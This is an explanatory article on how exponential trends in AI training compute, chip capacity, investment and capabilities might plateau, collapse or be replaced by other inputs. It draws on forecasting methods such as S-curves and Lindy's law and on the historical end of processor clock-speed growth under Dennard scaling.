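# How exponential growth in AI compute, data and investment might end

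## What are the inputs to AI, how fast do they grow, and what would count as an end?

Companies build modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, by running very large amounts of data through specialised chips. This takes computing power, data, electricity, researchers and money, and developers have increased most of these inputs exponentially for over a decade. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks them, estimates that the computing power used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by almost three million. Chips, power stations and investors' money are all finite, so this growth has to stop at some point, but it is much harder to predict how. An input might level off, fall sharply, or matter less because something else has replaced it.

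Forecasters usually start from these trends. In 2024 Epoch AI recommended assuming that training compute will grow 4 to 5 times a year, before accounting for bottlenecks. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau (for instance, for lack of data or energy), continue at its current pace, or speed up dramatically.

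The timing of plans for making AI safe depends on such forecasts. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that each lab commit not to take its models past a set limit until its ability to understand and monitor them reaches a particular milestone. The time safety researchers have before a lab reaches the limit depends partly on how fast the inputs grow, so a wrong growth forecast leads to a wrong estimate of how long they have.

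### Reading exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If a lab's largest training run starts at 1 unit and doubles every year, it reaches 2 units after one year, 4 after two, 8 after three and 1,024 after ten. On an ordinary chart, this growth looks almost flat in the first few years and very steep in the last few. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by ten, the same numbers form a straight line, and the steeper the line, the faster the growth.

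The doubling time follows from the yearly growth factor g:

doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 / log g

For g = 5 that gives 5.2 months. Analysts also count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and 5× a year is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. A downward bend in the line shows that growth has slowed, but it has not necessarily stopped. A trend that drops from 5× a year to 2× is still exponential.

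### Inputs and capabilities

"Compute" can mean either the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations), or the hardware capacity to perform them. A common unit of capacity is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model. Companies also use their chips to run experiments and answer users' requests.

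Training data is the text, code, images and practice tasks from which a model learns. Investment pays for the other inputs, and a large part of it is capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as chips, data centres and power supply. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to increased spending and a smaller part to better hardware. The remaining inputs are electricity and research effort. Research effort matters largely because it improves algorithmic efficiency, which means that less compute is needed over time to reach a given performance.

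Capabilities, meaning what the finished systems can do, can change pace separately from the inputs. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one scale. Its best score has risen in a roughly straight line, by 14 points a year since September 2024, while training compute was multiplying. The straightness means little in itself, because the designers of an index choose its scale. Epoch AI also found that the best score began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, about when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason before they answer, yet it still describes the growth of training compute since 2020 with a single rate.

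A more recent acceleration is in pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models, the loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025 (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). This too is a result of training, and more compute, better data or better methods could each have contributed to it.

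AI benchmarks can also stop showing progress when models approach the maximum score. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 90.2% in 2025, then stopped improving because models had nearly reached the highest score they could legitimately get. That limit is about 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

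### The four factors of training compute

Training compute is a product of four factors:

training compute = number of chips × performance per chip × utilisation × duration

Performance per chip here means peak operations per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that peak that the chips achieve in practice. For example, 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second each would perform roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation.

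Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor for large models since 2018. The number of chips per run grew 1.69× a year, duration 1.53× and performance per chip 1.41×. Estimates for only 22 models suggest that utilisation grew about 1.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth and longer runs for about a third. The rates for chips, duration and performance multiply to 3.6×, a little below the 4.2× that the same analysis gives for training compute directly. The two figures differ because the records are incomplete, with different data missing for different models.

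Each factor has its own limit. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so a developer who starts at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5 from it. Money, factories and electricity limit the number of chips, and chip design and ultimately physics limit the performance of each chip.

Training runs may soon reach an economic limit on their length. A developer who waits can train on better chips with better methods, so a run that goes on too long ends up behind a shorter run that started later. Epoch AI puts the longest sensible run at about 9 months and expects frontier models, those with the most training compute at their release, to reach it around May 2027, with an uncertainty range of August 2025 to September 2029. After that, training compute would grow more slowly unless developers made up the difference with more chips. To maintain the growth rate since 2018, the number of chips per run would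 have to grow about 2.6× a year instead of 1.7×. That may be feasible, but adding chips is the most expensive way to increase training compute.

### Current growth rates

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the group updated on 5 November 2026, has these headline figures:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Trend since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.7 | 2020 |
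| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 | 2024 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 | 2023 |

The dashboard also lists the cost of training as growing 3.5× a year. Multiplying that by the growth in performance per dollar gives 5.2×, close to the figure for training compute. The figures cover different periods, so this is only a rough check, but it shows how much of the growth in compute comes from higher spending.

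The growth rates in the first two rows of the table cannot both continue indefinitely. Longer runs explain some of the gap between them. But if duration grows 1.4× a year, as Epoch AI estimates it has since 2020, the hardware capacity that the largest run occupies still grows about 3.6× a year, faster than the 2.5× growth in the world's chip capacity. The largest run would therefore take a bigger share of the world's chips each year, and that share cannot exceed 100%.

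### How good are the estimates?

Epoch AI estimates the growth rate by plotting the logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date and fitting a straight line. It then resamples the models at random many times and refits the line each time to get a range. For the 5× figure, it reports a 90% interval of 4× to 6×.

That interval doesn't include the uncertainty from the analyst's choices, which matter about as much. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI found that training compute had grown 4.1× a year since 2010 for all notable models and 5.3× for those that ranked in the top ten by compute when they came out. Counting only the years after 2018 lowered the top-ten figure to 4.2×. Including two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, lowered it again to 3.3×. Compute for language models as a whole had grown 9.5× a year since 2017, mostly because they started small and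 were catching up.

Estimates of growth in training compute are less certain over shorter periods. For February 2022 to May 2024, the central estimate was 4.4× a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5× to 11.8×. More than two years of data could not rule out a severe slowdown or a doubling of the pace, so an end to the trend could take years to show in the statistics. Extrapolating over longer periods has worked fairly well. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020, growth of 4× a year leads to 1 × 10^25 FLOP at the release date of GPT-4 and 4 × 10^25 at that of Google's Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's direct estimates for the two models are 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25.

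The figure for performance per dollar uses estimated sales and prices for 24 chips from 2023 to 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the combined peak performance of all the chips sold by the money spent on them. The 90% interval is 36% to 66% a year. Peak performance comes from specification sheets, so real workloads get less, and some of the chips sold were not yet running. Sales volumes are also uncertain. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) notes that the underlying database relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates.

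Compute is hardest to estimate for the most recent training runs, because the labs usually keep it secret. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train the company's Claude models. He said that most of those released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. The largest run known to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

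In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov, who had guessed 3 × 10^26 for one line of Claude models, halved an estimate of the hardware behind them. Nesov also noted that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. So the 5× trend is reasonably well supported for 2020 to 2025 but less so for 2026, and the models with the most compute are no longer reliably the most capable.

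### Plateau, collapse and substitution

In a plateau, growth falls towards zero and the input stays at the level it has reached. A workable test is growth below 10% a year for two years in a row, with no large drop from the peak. Growth in newly sold chip capacity has slowed from about 6× a year in 2023 to 2.5×, but that is still far above the 10% threshold.

The test uses two years because a one-year test would have indicated a plateau in chip performance per dollar just before the steepest rise in the series. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips.

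In a collapse, the yearly flow of an input falls well below its peak and stays there for years. Half the peak for three years is a reasonable cut-off. The stock of installed chips falls more slowly than sales, because chips keep working until they wear out or their owners retire them. When sales plateau, the stock keeps growing for a while. If buyers take the same number of chips every year and each chip lasts five years, the stock stops growing once it equals five years of sales.

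Substitution means that one input has stopped growing, by either of the tests above, while the result it contributed to stays on its old trend and another input accounts for the difference. Showing this takes at least two charts, and the last condition is hard to establish because several inputs usually change at once. All these cut-offs are conventions, and other values would work, provided the analyst picks them before looking at the data.

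Whether growth has ended also depends on what is measured. By Epoch AI's figures, buyers spent $23 billion on Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in the third quarter of 2024 and $0.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a fall of 97%. Someone who tracked only those chips would see a collapse, though they would need more years of data to confirm it. Over the same period, spending on all the chips in the data rose from $32 billion to $60 billion because buyers had switched to Blackwell chips, so growth in AI chips as a whole had not ended.

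Whether growth appears to have ended can also depend on the unit used to measure it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while the compute behind it grew 2.6×. If chip sales levelled off, the amount of useful work AI does could keep rising for some time.

Companies and governments can also stop a trend on purpose. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, has already delayed the first training stage of its next model by at least six weeks. At 5× a year, six weeks of growth is a factor of about 1.2, which is too small to see on a chart whose individual points may be off by more than that.

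A lasting cap would produce a flat line and meet the test for a plateau, so a deliberate limit is a cause of a plateau, not a separate category. The cause still affects what happens next, because people can lift a limit they have set. If chips and untested methods have accumulated in the meantime, there may be an overhang, meaning unused potential that allows a sudden jump. A cap on one input also gives developers a reason to push harder on the others.

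## Can the end of an exponential trend be read from its curve?

A plateau test that requires two years of slow growth can only confirm an ending after it has happened. To predict the ending sooner, forecasters often fit an S-shaped curve to the data and see where it flattens. This works reasonably well once the trend has passed the curve's midpoint. Before then, the data give a good estimate of the growth rate but almost no information about the level at which growth will stop.

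### The logistic curve

The most common S-curve is the logistic curve, which Pierre-François Verhulst developed in 1838 to describe population growth:

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, and t0 is the date at which x reaches half of K. That date is also the inflection point, when the yearly increase stops getting larger and begins to shrink. At any moment the quantity grows at the rate

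r(1 − x/K)

The damping term (1 − x/K) is very close to 1 while x is tiny compared with K, so the curve is nearly exponential whatever the value of K.

The table shows a quantity that initially grows 5× a year, as training compute has. Its r is the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.61.

| Share of ceiling reached | Growth rate at that moment, per year | Growth over the past year | Time until half the ceiling |
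|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9× | 5.0× | 2.9 years |
| 5% | 4.6× | 4.8× | 1.8 years |
| 10% | 4.3× | 4.6× | 1.4 years |
| 25% | 3.3× | 4.0× | 8 months |
| 50% | 2.2× | 3.0× | none |

At a tenth of its ceiling, the quantity is still growing 4.3× a year. Epoch AI's 90% interval for training compute runs from 4× to 6×, so nobody could tell this slowdown from an error in the estimates. Yet the quantity reaches half its ceiling only 1.4 years later. Growth over the past year, which is closer to what analysts measure, responds even more slowly because it includes months when the ceiling was further away. It drops to 4× only eight months before the midpoint. Confirmation, meaning two consecutive years of growth below 10%, comes about 3.3 years after the midpoint.

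Early data can't distinguish one ceiling from another either. The quantity is now growing 4.92× a year if its ceiling is 100 times the current level, and 4.99× if its ceiling is 1,000 times that level. No estimate of AI compute is anywhere near precise enough to detect the difference.

### Why S-curve forecasts fail

If a trend followed a logistic curve exactly and the measurements were perfect, three data points would be enough to calculate the ceiling. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) point out that real processes need not slow down the way a logistic curve does. They construct a family of sigmoids (S-shaped curves) that grow exponentially until they reach half the ceiling, where damping suddenly sets in. Below that level, the curves are identical, so even infinitely many perfect measurements would not reveal which ceiling lies ahead. A limited electricity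 supply could similarly have no effect on AI chip purchases until the spare power ran out.

Noise makes the problem worse even when the curve really is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues made 500 estimates of a logistic curve's ceiling, each from five noisy points early in the curve. The true ceiling was 1. The estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when the researchers supplied the true growth rate. These averages are weak evidence that early data reveal the ceiling, because the researchers had assumed in advance that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely. A forecaster who ignored the data would have answered 1, the midpoint of that range.

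A simulation in the blog post *Trying to fit a logistic curve* made no such assumption. With 16 noisy points from below 12% of the ceiling, standard software found no solution. It also failed with points up to the midpoint. With points up to 88% of the ceiling, it estimated the ceiling at between 0.83 and 1.70 times its true value, and with points up to 95%, between 0.90 and 1.18. More data from the early part of the curve hardly helps. A commenter who tried 10,000 early points estimated the growth rate well but the ceiling still poorly.

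In practice, most errors put the end of growth too early or the ceiling too low. Sandberg and colleagues found that fitted curves tend to place the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. In 1956 M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Many others have since predicted an imminent peak, but production has kept increasing. A July 2020 paper used a logistic model to forecast a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections, but there had been at least ten times as many by September 2021. These examples show that the error is common, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because they are failures rather than a representative sample and some of the oil forecasts did not come from fitted curves.

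*Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, explains that estimates of the ceiling tend to be too low because a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows. It recommends choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues similarly suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, except in processes where damping is strong from the start, for which the estimate is more likely to be too high.

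### How large is the error, and can it be corrected?

In the Oxford doctoral thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) measured the bias by simulating 10,000 logistic curves, each with 50 noisy data points, and estimating their ceilings at different stages. When a curve had reached 5% of its ceiling, the median estimate was about 0.4 times the true ceiling, and three quarters of the estimates were below 0.55 times. Another popular fitting method had a better median, 0.7 times the true ceiling, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times. The bias lasted until the curve had reached 30% to 40% of its ceiling. For a quantity that starts out growing 5× a year, that is three to six months before the midpoint.

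Wagenvoort's correction relies on the fact that the same early data give good estimates of the growth rate and the amount of noise. It works as follows:

- Simulate many new curves with the estimated growth rate and noise, and with a known ceiling.
- Fit each of them at different stages, to find out by what factor the method underestimates the ceiling at each stage.
- Work out which stage the real data have probably reached, and divide the original estimate by the factor for that stage.

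For simulated curves at 5% of their ceiling, this brought the median estimate close to the true value, and the middle half of estimates fell between 0.6 and 1.25 times that value. That is a large improvement, but the method assumes that the type of curve and the type of noise are known, and that nothing changes the underlying process. It is also less accurate with noisier data. The simulations used a noise level of 0.1, while Wagenvoort estimated about 0.5 for solar capacity and 0.4 for electric car sales. The record for electric car sales was only 15 years long, and the one for frontier language models is even shorter.

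The thesis also compares 120 historical cases of technologies spreading, where growth usually began to slow earlier than on a logistic curve. On the best-fitting curve, a quantity that started out growing 5× a year would be growing 3.5× a year at a tenth of its ceiling, and would reach half the ceiling 1.7 years later. If AI inputs behave like those technologies, there would be slightly more warning than a logistic curve would give. But Wagenvoort included only technologies with a complete S-curve and removed any later decline from the data, so the comparison can't show how often growth ends in a collapse. Long-range forecasts also remain very uncertain, even with these regularities. Wagenvoort's 90% interval for the world's solar power in 2050 runs from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year.

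### Lindy's law

Another approach ignores the shape of the curve and uses only its age. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He saw nothing special about the timing of his visit, so he assumed a 50% chance that it fell within the middle half of the Wall's lifetime. If he was at the beginning of that middle half, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past. If he was at the end, it would be a third as long. Gott therefore gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later, as Caves recounts in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. The general formula is

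P(it lasts at least Y times its present age again) = 1/(1 + Y)

When Y = 1, the probability is one half, so the median forecast is that a trend will continue for as long as it has already lasted. This is also known as Lindy's law, after a New York delicatessen where comedians discussed how long shows would run.

The answer depends heavily on when the trend began. For Epoch AI's two trends in training compute, which start in 2010 and 2020, the formula gives these forecasts at the end of 2026:

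| Start of trend | Age | Median end | 50% interval | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 17 years | 2043 | 2032 to 2077 | 11% |
| 2020 | 7 years | 2033 | 2029 to 2047 | 22% |

Both start dates are defensible, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. An analyst can therefore make the predicted end earlier or later by redefining the trend.

The derivation has a flaw too. In a follow-up paper, Caves (2008) shows that Gott's reasoning is valid for someone who knows that a thing is in progress but not how old it is. Once its age is known, the forecast depends on how long things of that kind usually last. In 1996 Gott applied the rule to the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had last won the World Series in 1917. The rule gave them a 10% chance of winning again by 2005, the year they eventually won. If every team had an equal chance each year,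 the figure would be 26%. Caves concludes that the rule suits only phenomena with no identifiable time scale. AI inputs have several, such as the time it takes to build a power station and the roughly nine months after which a longer training run stops making sense.

### The dispute over AI trends

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander defended applying Lindy's law to AI. He was responding to the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. The slogan is true, and the essay gives the flight speed record as an example, but it doesn't specify when a trend will end. Alexander thinks the best forecasts come from understanding the process, as when epidemiologists know how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. He offers Lindy's law as the default for people without that understanding. If the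 current era of AI began in 2019, it is seven years old, and Lindy's law gives a 22% chance that the trend will end within the next two years. He thinks anyone who expects an earlier end should either offer a model of why or explain why they reject the default.

In Alexander's examples, forecasters predicted a slowdown too early. The UN repeatedly predicted that birth rates would level off in countries where they then kept falling at the same pace. Energy forecasters repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would soon flatten, but it didn't.

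The essay's main example is the time horizon of AI models, which the evaluator METR measures as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts GPT-4's at 4 minutes. METR had found that time horizons doubled every seven months. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the results for 15 leading models and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out. Alexander reports that the next model to appear departed from their curve.

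Sandberg and colleagues would expect such a fit to place the inflection point just before the present, whether or not growth was really slowing. Ge and colleagues made this more likely by minimising the error in the time horizon itself rather than in its logarithm. As a result, the few recent models with the longest horizons dominated the fit, and the earlier years of exponential growth counted for very little. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that data alone can't rule out either kind of curve, and wrote that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

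They also proposed a model in which AI capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for its training in reasoning. In such a model, total capability can keep growing quickly while one component flattens, as long as another is still rising. How long this substitution lasts depends on whether developers find a third component, and fitting curves to the first two cannot show whether they will.

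Critics of Lindy's law object to forecasting a trend without considering its causes. Schubert (2026) argued in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* that a cautious, evidence-based view may no longer favour the idea that human-level AI is far away. A commenter on the post replied that extrapolating a trend is worthless without an explanation of what drives it. The commenter noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown 300-fold in three years, to $30 billion, and that six more years at that rate would take it to $2.7 quadrillion, while the world economy produces $111 trillion a year. Under Lindy's law, the commenter added, a driver who has gone 100 metres should expect to go another 100, even with a wall 10 metres ahead.

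Another commenter answered that the law implies only a few more years of such growth, until about 2028. Even three more years would bring Anthropic's revenue to $9 trillion in 2029, while a leaked company projection for that year was around $150 billion, one sixtieth as much. The company's planners know things about customers and capacity that the trend line leaves out. Alexander also prefers causal models where they exist, so the disagreement is about how well anyone understands what drives a trend. That understanding may be very limited for capabilities. For chips, electricity and money, analysts can count factories, grid connections and budgets, so they have much less reason to rely on a trend's age.

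### How well has simple extrapolation worked?

Extrapolation has a fairly good record in at least one area, the cost of technologies. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected 10 to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They made forecasts from earlier dates using only the data up to that point, and compared them with actual costs. A simple exponential trend in time did almost as well as the best method, Wright's law, in which costs fall as cumulative production rises. This is because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, which makes the two methods nearly equivalent. Annual production rarely fell much in these data, so they provide little evidence of how AI costs would change after a collapse in investment.

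Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, went on to work out how wrong such forecasts tend to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it moves by a fixed average amount each year plus a random shock that is never undone. In the simplest version, a forecast τ years ahead from m yearly changes has an average squared error proportional to

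τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from the random shocks, which accumulate, and the second from misjudging the average rate of change. With five years of data, the typical error ten years ahead is five times the error one year ahead. They tested the approach on more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. After they allowed for shocks that carry over from one year to the next, the errors were about as large as the model predicted. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or severely enough to make forecasting useless. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

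This is evidence against assuming that a steady trend is about to end. But Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. The fastest trend in their data, the cost of DNA sequencing, improved about 2.3-fold a year, less than half the pace of training compute. Their trends also track costs, whereas compute is an input. An input that keeps doubling needs more factories, electricity and money each time, while a price that keeps halving falls by fewer dollars each time.

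### Estimating the ceiling from other evidence

An input's ceiling is easier to estimate from those physical and financial needs than from its curve, and a rough estimate can be good enough. If growth continues at a factor of g per year, a quantity now at level x will reach a ceiling K in log(K/x) / log g years. Misjudging the ceiling by a factor of ten therefore changes the estimated date by only 1.4 years if growth is 5× a year, provided that nothing else stops it first. At 2.5× a year, the recent growth rate of newly sold chip capacity, the error is 2.5 years. By comparison, the 50% interval from Lindy's law spans 18 years even with the later start date.

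This calculation predicts when a trend will end, but not how. A logistic curve can only rise, so fitting one to the data assumes that the input won't collapse. An input heading for a plateau can have the same growth record as one that is about to collapse or be replaced by another. To tell them apart, forecasters need to know what is driving the growth and how earlier trends with similar causes ended.

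## What happened when chip clock speeds and Moore's law met their limits?

The clock speed of processors, the number of cycles they run per second, grew exponentially until about 2003 and then nearly stopped growing. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, has slowed gradually but is still going. Both trends came from making transistors smaller, but increasing clock speed also required the voltage to keep falling, and in the early 2000s it no longer could.

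### Dennard scaling

A transistor is an electronic switch, and a voltage on its gate turns the current through it on or off. Each switch charges or discharges a small capacitance, C, which takes energy in proportion to the square of the supply voltage, V. A transistor that switches f times a second therefore uses a power of about

P ≈ C × V² × f

In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard analysed what happens when chip makers shrink transistors and lower the voltage in the same proportion. Circuits become faster and cheaper and use less energy, while the power per unit of area stays the same (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, 2005).

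With each new generation of chips, manufacturers usually shrank every length to 0.7 times its previous value, which halves the area of a transistor, according to a University of Notre Dame lecture. The table shows the effects of one such shrink, with and without the lower voltage. All values are relative to the previous generation.

| | Voltage falls, clock speeds up | Voltage stays, clock speeds up | Voltage and clock both stay |
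|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Transistors in the same area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

While the voltage fell, each generation of chips offered twice as many transistors, running 1.4 times as fast, for the same heat. Once the voltage stopped falling, the same improvement doubled the heat. Even if the clock speed stayed the same, a chip filled with the smaller transistors produced 40% more heat per unit of area.

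### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor leaks a little current even when it is switched off. The gate voltage at which it turns on is called the threshold voltage, and the leakage rises exponentially as this threshold falls. The steepness of the rise depends on temperature, so making transistors smaller doesn't reduce it. In an example from Horowitz and colleagues, lowering the threshold by about 160 millivolts increases the leakage 100-fold. They calculated an optimal threshold of 182 millivolts for a simple 90-nanometre circuit with a 1-volt supply. Multiplying that threshold by 0.7, a reduction of 55 millivolts, would make the leakage about five times as large.

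Chip makers could have lowered the supply voltage without lowering the threshold voltage, but transistors would then have switched more slowly. Supply voltage had fallen in step with transistor size, from 5 volts in the mid-1990s to about 1.3 volts at the 130-nanometre generation, and it hardly changed after that. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts the practical minimum near 1 volt. It also reports that the insulating layer under the gate leaked significantly once it was less than seven atoms thick. Manufacturers overcame the leakage problem with new materials, which Intel (2007) introduced in its 45-nanometre chips. Clock speeds did not resume their rapid rise, because the threshold problem remained.

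Clock speeds had also been rising faster than Dennard scaling could support. They roughly doubled with each generation instead of growing 1.4-fold, partly because designers split the work into shorter steps, so a signal passed through fewer transistors per cycle. Horowitz and colleagues count this among the main reasons power density rose 30-fold from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s. Steps can only get so short, so this source of growth was temporary, just as longer training runs are a temporary source of growth in AI compute. By the time voltage stopped falling, it had also used up much of the extra heat that chips could tolerate.

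### Forecasts of 10 and 20 gigahertz

In December 2000 Intel presented a transistor that it planned to use in 10-gigahertz processors within five to ten years, as Bekker (2000) reported in *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race*. The processors were to have more than 400 million transistors and run on less than 1 volt. The Pentium 4 of the day had 42 million transistors and ran at 1.5 gigahertz on 1.7 volts, according to AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*. Six months later, Intel (2001) forecast processors with a billion transistors running at nearly 20 gigahertz by about 2007. Its director of transistor research said that silicon development was accelerating.

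In November 2001, Intel named power consumption, heat and leakage as obstacles to faster chips (Intel, 2001). The company hoped to overcome them with a different transistor structure and a better gate insulator, and still aimed for ten times the speed with no increase in power. Its engineers therefore knew the cause of the coming slowdown more than a year in advance, and Dennard had noted as early as 1974 that not every voltage could shrink. But Intel overestimated how much of the problem it could fix.

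Sutter (2004), in *The Free Lunch Is Over*, dates the break in the clock speed trend to about the beginning of 2003. Intel's chips reached 2 gigahertz in August 2001. If speeds had kept growing at the earlier rate of about 1.6× a year, they would have reached 10 gigahertz in early 2005. Instead, they grew by less than 1.2× a year, to 3.4 gigahertz by the end of 2004.

In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, its next Pentium 4, and a related server chip (Burt, 2004, *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon*). It brought forward dual-core processors, which have two complete processing units on one chip, by 12 to 18 months. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* linked the decision to the power consumption of fast chips, although a spokesperson quoted by IT World Canada denied that engineering difficulties were the reason. That autumn, little more than three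 years after the forecast of 20 gigahertz, Intel also gave up on a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4, and its chief executive apologised for it in front of 4,000 people, as Tom's Hardware's *Larger cache to keep Pentium 4 competitive until arrival of dual-cores* reported.

The same forecasts were much more accurate about transistor counts. In January 2007 Intel was testing processors with hundreds of millions of transistors, about as it had predicted in 2000. But the IET, a British engineering institution, notes that clock speeds have stayed at a few gigahertz since 2004. If they had grown even 10% a year from 3.4 gigahertz, they would now be about 28 gigahertz, so they have clearly plateaued.

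### From faster chips to parallel ones

The formula for power also shows why chip makers turned to several cores. Two cores at half the clock speed can match one core at full speed if the work divides evenly. Slower circuits can run at a lower voltage, and if the voltage can fall by 20%, the two cores together use 64% of the single core's power (0.8²). Horowitz and colleagues add that distributing the data and collecting the results takes some energy, but usually not much.

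Graphics processors take this further, with thousands of simple arithmetic units. Their original purpose was to draw images, which means repeating the same calculation for many pixels. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and this work divides up just as well. Sutter's later essay *Welcome to the Jungle* describes multicore processors, graphics processors and cloud computing as a single move to parallel hardware.

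Chip designers then found that neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic. A number stored in 16 bits takes half the memory of one stored in 32 bits, and the circuits that multiply it are much smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. Nvidia's H100 can perform up to about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. This source of growth is limited too, because going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit.

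Specialised chips leave out the circuits that a particular task doesn't need. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* gives the example of Google's third-generation Tensor Processing Unit, a chip built for machine learning. It performed two to four times as many operations per second as Nvidia's V100 graphics processor, even though its transistors were made with an older manufacturing process. Nvidia later retook the lead on a standard benchmark with its H100. Designers can also remove a design's unnecessary circuits only once, so further gains have to come from elsewhere.

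### The cost of switching

Until 2003 almost any program ran faster on a new computer without changes. Afterwards, a program written as a single sequence of steps could use only one core, and Sutter warned that most existing applications would need significant redesign to benefit from the others. Hyperthreading, which runs two sequences of steps on one core, typically made even well-written parallel programs 5% to 15% faster.

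Some work cannot be divided at all. If a share p of a program's running time can be spread evenly over n cores, Amdahl's law gives the greatest possible speed-up:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 90% of a program's work can be split across cores (p = 0.9), eight cores make the program 4.7 times as fast. No number of cores can make it more than 10 times as fast, because the other 10% speeds up only with a faster core.

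The switch also moved the bottleneck from arithmetic to memory. According to Constantin, the peak arithmetic speed of computing hardware grew 90,000-fold in twenty years, while the rate at which standard memory can deliver data grew only 30-fold. Chips therefore spend part of their time waiting for data, which is one reason utilisation in AI training is well below 100%.

Some kinds of computing improved more slowly despite parallel hardware. *Green HPC* (2024) cites studies showing that growth in supercomputer performance slowed from 2008, one of which attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. Supercomputers were already highly parallel, so they had less to gain from the shift to multicore chips. *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023) treats the arrival of these chips as a surprise that affected some firms more than others.

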